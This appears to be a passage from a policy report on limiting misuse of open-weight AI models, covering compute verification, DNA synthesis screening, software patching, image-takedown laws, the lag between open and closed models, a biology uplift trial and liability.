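Baker and colleagues based their study on published research and 18 expert interviews, and released it as a working paper before peer review. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more development is done. An agreement signed next year would have to rely mostly on the last three rows of the table, together with ordinary inspections.

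### Whether coarse measures are enough

Researchers disagree about how much detail an agreement between rivals would need. Rahman and Tajdari think the fundamental question is whether a chip is training a model. They point to a proposed international agreement that would restrict large training runs but not inference. Under such an agreement, inspectors could measure the share of chips used for training, or the total amount of training, without needing to know what anyone asked the models.

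Cankaya expects these measures to fall short. His examples of possible rules include allowing only approved models and banning uses such as covert influence campaigns. A company could devote 20% of its chips to training whether it was improving a customer-service assistant or building a model for cyberattacks. He therefore wants evidence that can identify every calculation a model performs.

How precise the checks must be depends on the rule. If rivals agreed only to forbid training runs above 10^26 FLOP, coarse measures could be quite effective. With its 10% margin of error, the site in the last example would need about 290 days of unexplained work to reach that limit, which gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies time to notice. It would reach a limit of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, and several sites working together would reach it sooner. The same margin therefore becomes less acceptable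 as training grows more efficient.

The share of chips used for training is the weaker of the two coarse measures, because a sensor may count much of reinforcement learning as inference. A company could therefore truthfully report a low share while training a very capable model. An agreement that used this measure would have to specify whether producing training data counts as training.

More detailed evidence doesn't always give clearer answers. Recomputation can establish whether a company ran an approved model, because the recomputed answer either matches the original or doesn't. Deciding whether a conversation was part of an influence campaign takes judgement, and Cankaya would give that task to AI programs. Commenters on his draft object that such programs would raise many false alarms, and that a state could cheat unnoticed once inspectors had learned to dismiss the alarms. He acknowledges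 that how to tell a fault from a breach is unresolved, and his draft leaves the investigation to later work.

The coarse methods have the same problem to a lesser degree, so rivals would have to agree in advance on what happens after a failed check. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then conduct a focused investigation, and only then demand closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown of the cluster.

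## Guarding against harm when the misuse cannot be seen

Inspecting data centres does nothing about a person who alters a model at home. But that person can do little damage without a further step, such as ordering a piece of DNA, breaking into a company's network or posting a fake nude picture of a classmate. The DNA supplier can refuse the order, the company can repair its network and the website can delete the picture, even if they don't know whether an AI model was involved.

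*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain that runs from the development of a capability and its spread to users, through a potentially harmful use, to an initial harm and its wider impact. Limits on releasing weights act on the start of the chain. "Adaptation" takes as given which models exist and who has them, and acts on the later stages. It can make a harmful use harder (avoidance), keep the use from succeeding (defence) or limit the damage afterwards (remedy). For example, a company whose staff are targeted by fraudulent emails can hide employees' contact details, train them to recognise such emails, and plant false documents among the real ones in case a thief gets in.

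The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing, so they would put the defence in email filters and browsers, where more information is available. They favour resilience, which means preparing before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage, and spreading the work across many institutions so that no single failure is disastrous.

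### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Anyone who wants to build a virus from its published genetic sequence needs the physical DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialised companies. The company can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check that the customer is a real laboratory with a reason to want it. This screening is avoidance in Bernardi and colleagues' sense, and it works equally well whether the customer learned the method from an AI model or from textbooks.

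In the United States, screening began as voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The 2024 version made federal research funding conditional on buying synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from suppliers that followed the screening rules, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking whether they had done so.

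A new U.S. policy on DNA screening had appeared by late November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls it workable for federally funded science but says Congress would have to cover everyone else. A private buyer can therefore still look for a company that does not screen. Many large suppliers screen voluntarily through an industry consortium, but *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, a 2026 forum post, says no country had yet passed a law requiring all suppliers to screen.

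Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to close this gap in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to make suppliers screen both orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* adds that suppliers would undergo audits and help detect orders that a customer has split among several companies, a tactic similar to compute structuring. Fines could reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies. Even if Congress passes the bill before it lapses in January 2027, the Commerce Department would still have to write the regulations.

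The bill would apply to every supplier that sells to American customers, wherever it is based. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects such market-access rules to spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American business. That seems plausible for large exporters, but a small supplier that sells only in its own country would have no reason to start screening, and an attacker may need only one such supplier.

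Traditional screening software looks for resemblance to listed organisms, so it can miss AI-designed proteins that work like a known toxin but have a different sequence. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that screening software had missed some of these designs. After an update, it caught about 97% of the ones most likely to work. The American standard was due to shift from checking for resemblance to checking for function on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) wrote in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to comply.

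### Finding and patching software flaws first

Most break-ins that exploit software depend on a flaw that its maker has not fixed or the victim has not patched. Attackers and defenders can both use AI models to search for such flaws. If defenders find a flaw first and everyone installs the patch, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw, even with an uncensored model.

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report within 24 hours any flaw that attackers are already exploiting. From December 2027 they must also fix flaws and supply security updates, usually for at least five years, or risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover. The United States has concentrated on its own agencies. A 2021 directive told federal civilian agencies to fix newly listed flaws under active attack within two weeks by default. Neither rule requires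 ordinary companies to install updates.

That omission matters. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for the flaw that the WannaCry malware exploited 59 days later, but the attack still disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Hospitals are slow to patch because an update can break a scanner or force staff to take it out of service. Some equipment has no patch because its maker has gone out of business.

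Finding more flaws also creates more work for the people who fix them, many of whom are volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a file-transfer program built into billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws in early 2026 after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. A government that wants faster patching should probably spend at least as much on maintainers and on replacing old hospital equipment as on AI tools that find flaws.

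### Removing intimate images from platforms

A fake intimate image has already done some harm by the time the victim learns of it, but removing it can still prevent much of the damage, which grows as more people see and copy the picture.

The main American law on publishing intimate images without consent is the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' posts to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can fine platforms that don't comply. Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to take down illegal intimate images once they know of them, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. EU law requires platforms to handle notices promptly but sets no general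 deadline in hours.

These duties are enforceable because the image is public, the platform is a known company, and the victim has a strong reason to complain. Nobody has to establish who made the image or with what tool. The main limit is that the duties don't reach every image. Victims cannot report images they have not found, and many circulate in private chats. Some websites exist to host this material and ignore requests from abroad. A search for identical copies may also miss a slightly altered one. Civil-liberties groups object that the American law has no penalty for false requests and no procedure for appealing against a removal, so platforms will delete lawful pictures and political satire to be safe. Congress could reduce that risk by adding both without extending the 48-hour deadline.

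### How much time the lag gives

All three controls take time to build. Supporters of adaptation think some time is available, because dangerous capabilities have generally appeared in closed models before reaching open-weight ones. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer".

Toner argues that as any given level of AI ability becomes cheaper to reproduce, keeping one fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, out of everyone's hands means controlling more and more people. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until inspectors had to worry about the traces in ordinary soil. She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed preventing the spread of such abilities indefinitely. Toner would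 accept a delay of a year or two and use it to strengthen defences.

The actual delay seems to be shorter than that. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January, on an index that combines many tests. That gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. However, *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, argues that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest, which would make it seven or eight months.

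The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in cybersecurity separately in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and they include no active defenders. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

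The gap between open and closed models may not keep shrinking. AISI warns that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump that closed models made in April 2026. A later open model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But if the American developer's unconfirmed claim about Z.AI's September model is right, an open model caught up with Mythos Preview in about five months.

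The table sets these lags beside the time that various preparations have taken.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Open models catch up with closed ones, in general | 4 months |
| Open models catch up with closed ones, in cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Organisations patch half of the flaws known to be under attack, once a fix exists | About 55 days |
| American platforms prepare for the 48-hour removal duty | 12 months |
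| The US government replaces its DNA-screening framework | More than 14 months (planned: 90 days) |
| The Cyber Resilience Act goes from entry into force to full application | 36 months |

The 55-day figure comes from Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches and excludes the time needed to write the fix. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. If a defender found a flaw on the day a new closed model appeared, and the maker used all 90 days, it would take 145 days, or nearly five months, for half of the affected organisations to patch it. The other half would still be exposed, and an open model with the same ability might already be available.

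So the buffer gives well-run organisations time to fix particular flaws, but it is far too short to pass a law. Legislatures that wait until a closed model shows a dangerous ability will act too late, which is a reason to write screening and patching rules in advance. Toner also suggests lengthening the buffer by forecasting abilities earlier and postponing some open releases.

### Where preparation may never catch up

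Toner concedes that the buffer could be too short, or the defences too hard to build, to prevent enormous damage. Critics think this is likely wherever attacking is easier than defending. Their strongest example is biology. A software company can copy a patch to a billion machines overnight, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and then given to people one at a time, while the disease spreads by itself. The first approved Covid-19 vaccine was developed at record speed and still came about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

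Published weights also stay available after the buffer ends. If an open model gave the world's malicious users a combined 1% chance each year of causing a major outbreak, the chance of at least one over 30 years would be 26%. A government that used those years to build lasting defences, such as disease monitoring, mask stockpiles and faster vaccines, would lower the annual risk, but people would also keep finding better ways to use the old model.

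How worrying this is depends on whether AI helps amateurs do dangerous laboratory work. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule this out in testing. The best public evidence so far is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

Researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them could search the internet. Half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the results did not know which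 group had produced them.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also got further through most procedures. After seeing the data, the team designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

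The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. The tasks also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so a real attempt would have been harder.

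The study provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes, and the researchers warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. It also can't establish how later models would perform. Participants struggled with one task largely because the models kept giving them wrong DNA sequences, a kind of error that newer and more specialised models make less often.

The result gives a rough idea of what open-weight models offered novices by the spring of 2026. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index that April, slightly above the 150.0 of GPT-5, the highest-scoring model available in the trial. The index measures general ability, so Kimi K2.6 may be better or worse than GPT-5 at biology.

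The critics' case is therefore strongest for models that are clearly more capable than those in the trial. A four-month buffer helps little with such models if the defences take years, so a regulator has good reason to keep the weights closed for longer. A short delay helps much more in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same models and patches spread quickly.

### Making somebody pay for the harm

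Victims can also sue. Liability compensates them and, like other sanctions based on harm, gives people a reason to be careful. Both effects depend on finding the person responsible. Suppose a fraudster uses an altered model to cheat someone out of €20,000, the victim has a 2% chance of identifying the fraudster, and a successful claim recovers half the money on average. The claim's expected value is €200, which would hardly pay for an hour of a lawyer's time.

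The victim could sue the model's developer instead, but would have to show which model the fraudster used, and the scam messages alone rarely reveal it. Even then, courts are often reluctant to hold a manufacturer responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime. A rule that held developers liable anyway might stop them from publishing weights at all.

Liability works better against businesses. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and does not require victims to prove negligence. A company that sells a modified model can be liable if the model is defective and injures someone. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so the fraud victim would get nothing. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. *The open weight paradox* accepts that liability gives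 commercial actors an incentive but that it leaves non-commercial misuse unaddressed.

Businesses that control the later steps are more promising defendants. A legislature could make a DNA supplier liable for harm from an order it failed to screen, or a software maker liable for a known flaw it left open. These companies have addresses, records and insurance, and a court could judge their conduct without knowing who the attacker was. Bernardi and colleagues list compensation schemes among the possible remedies. When no one can be held liable, a public fund could pay victims without identifying who was responsible, though it would not deter future attackers.
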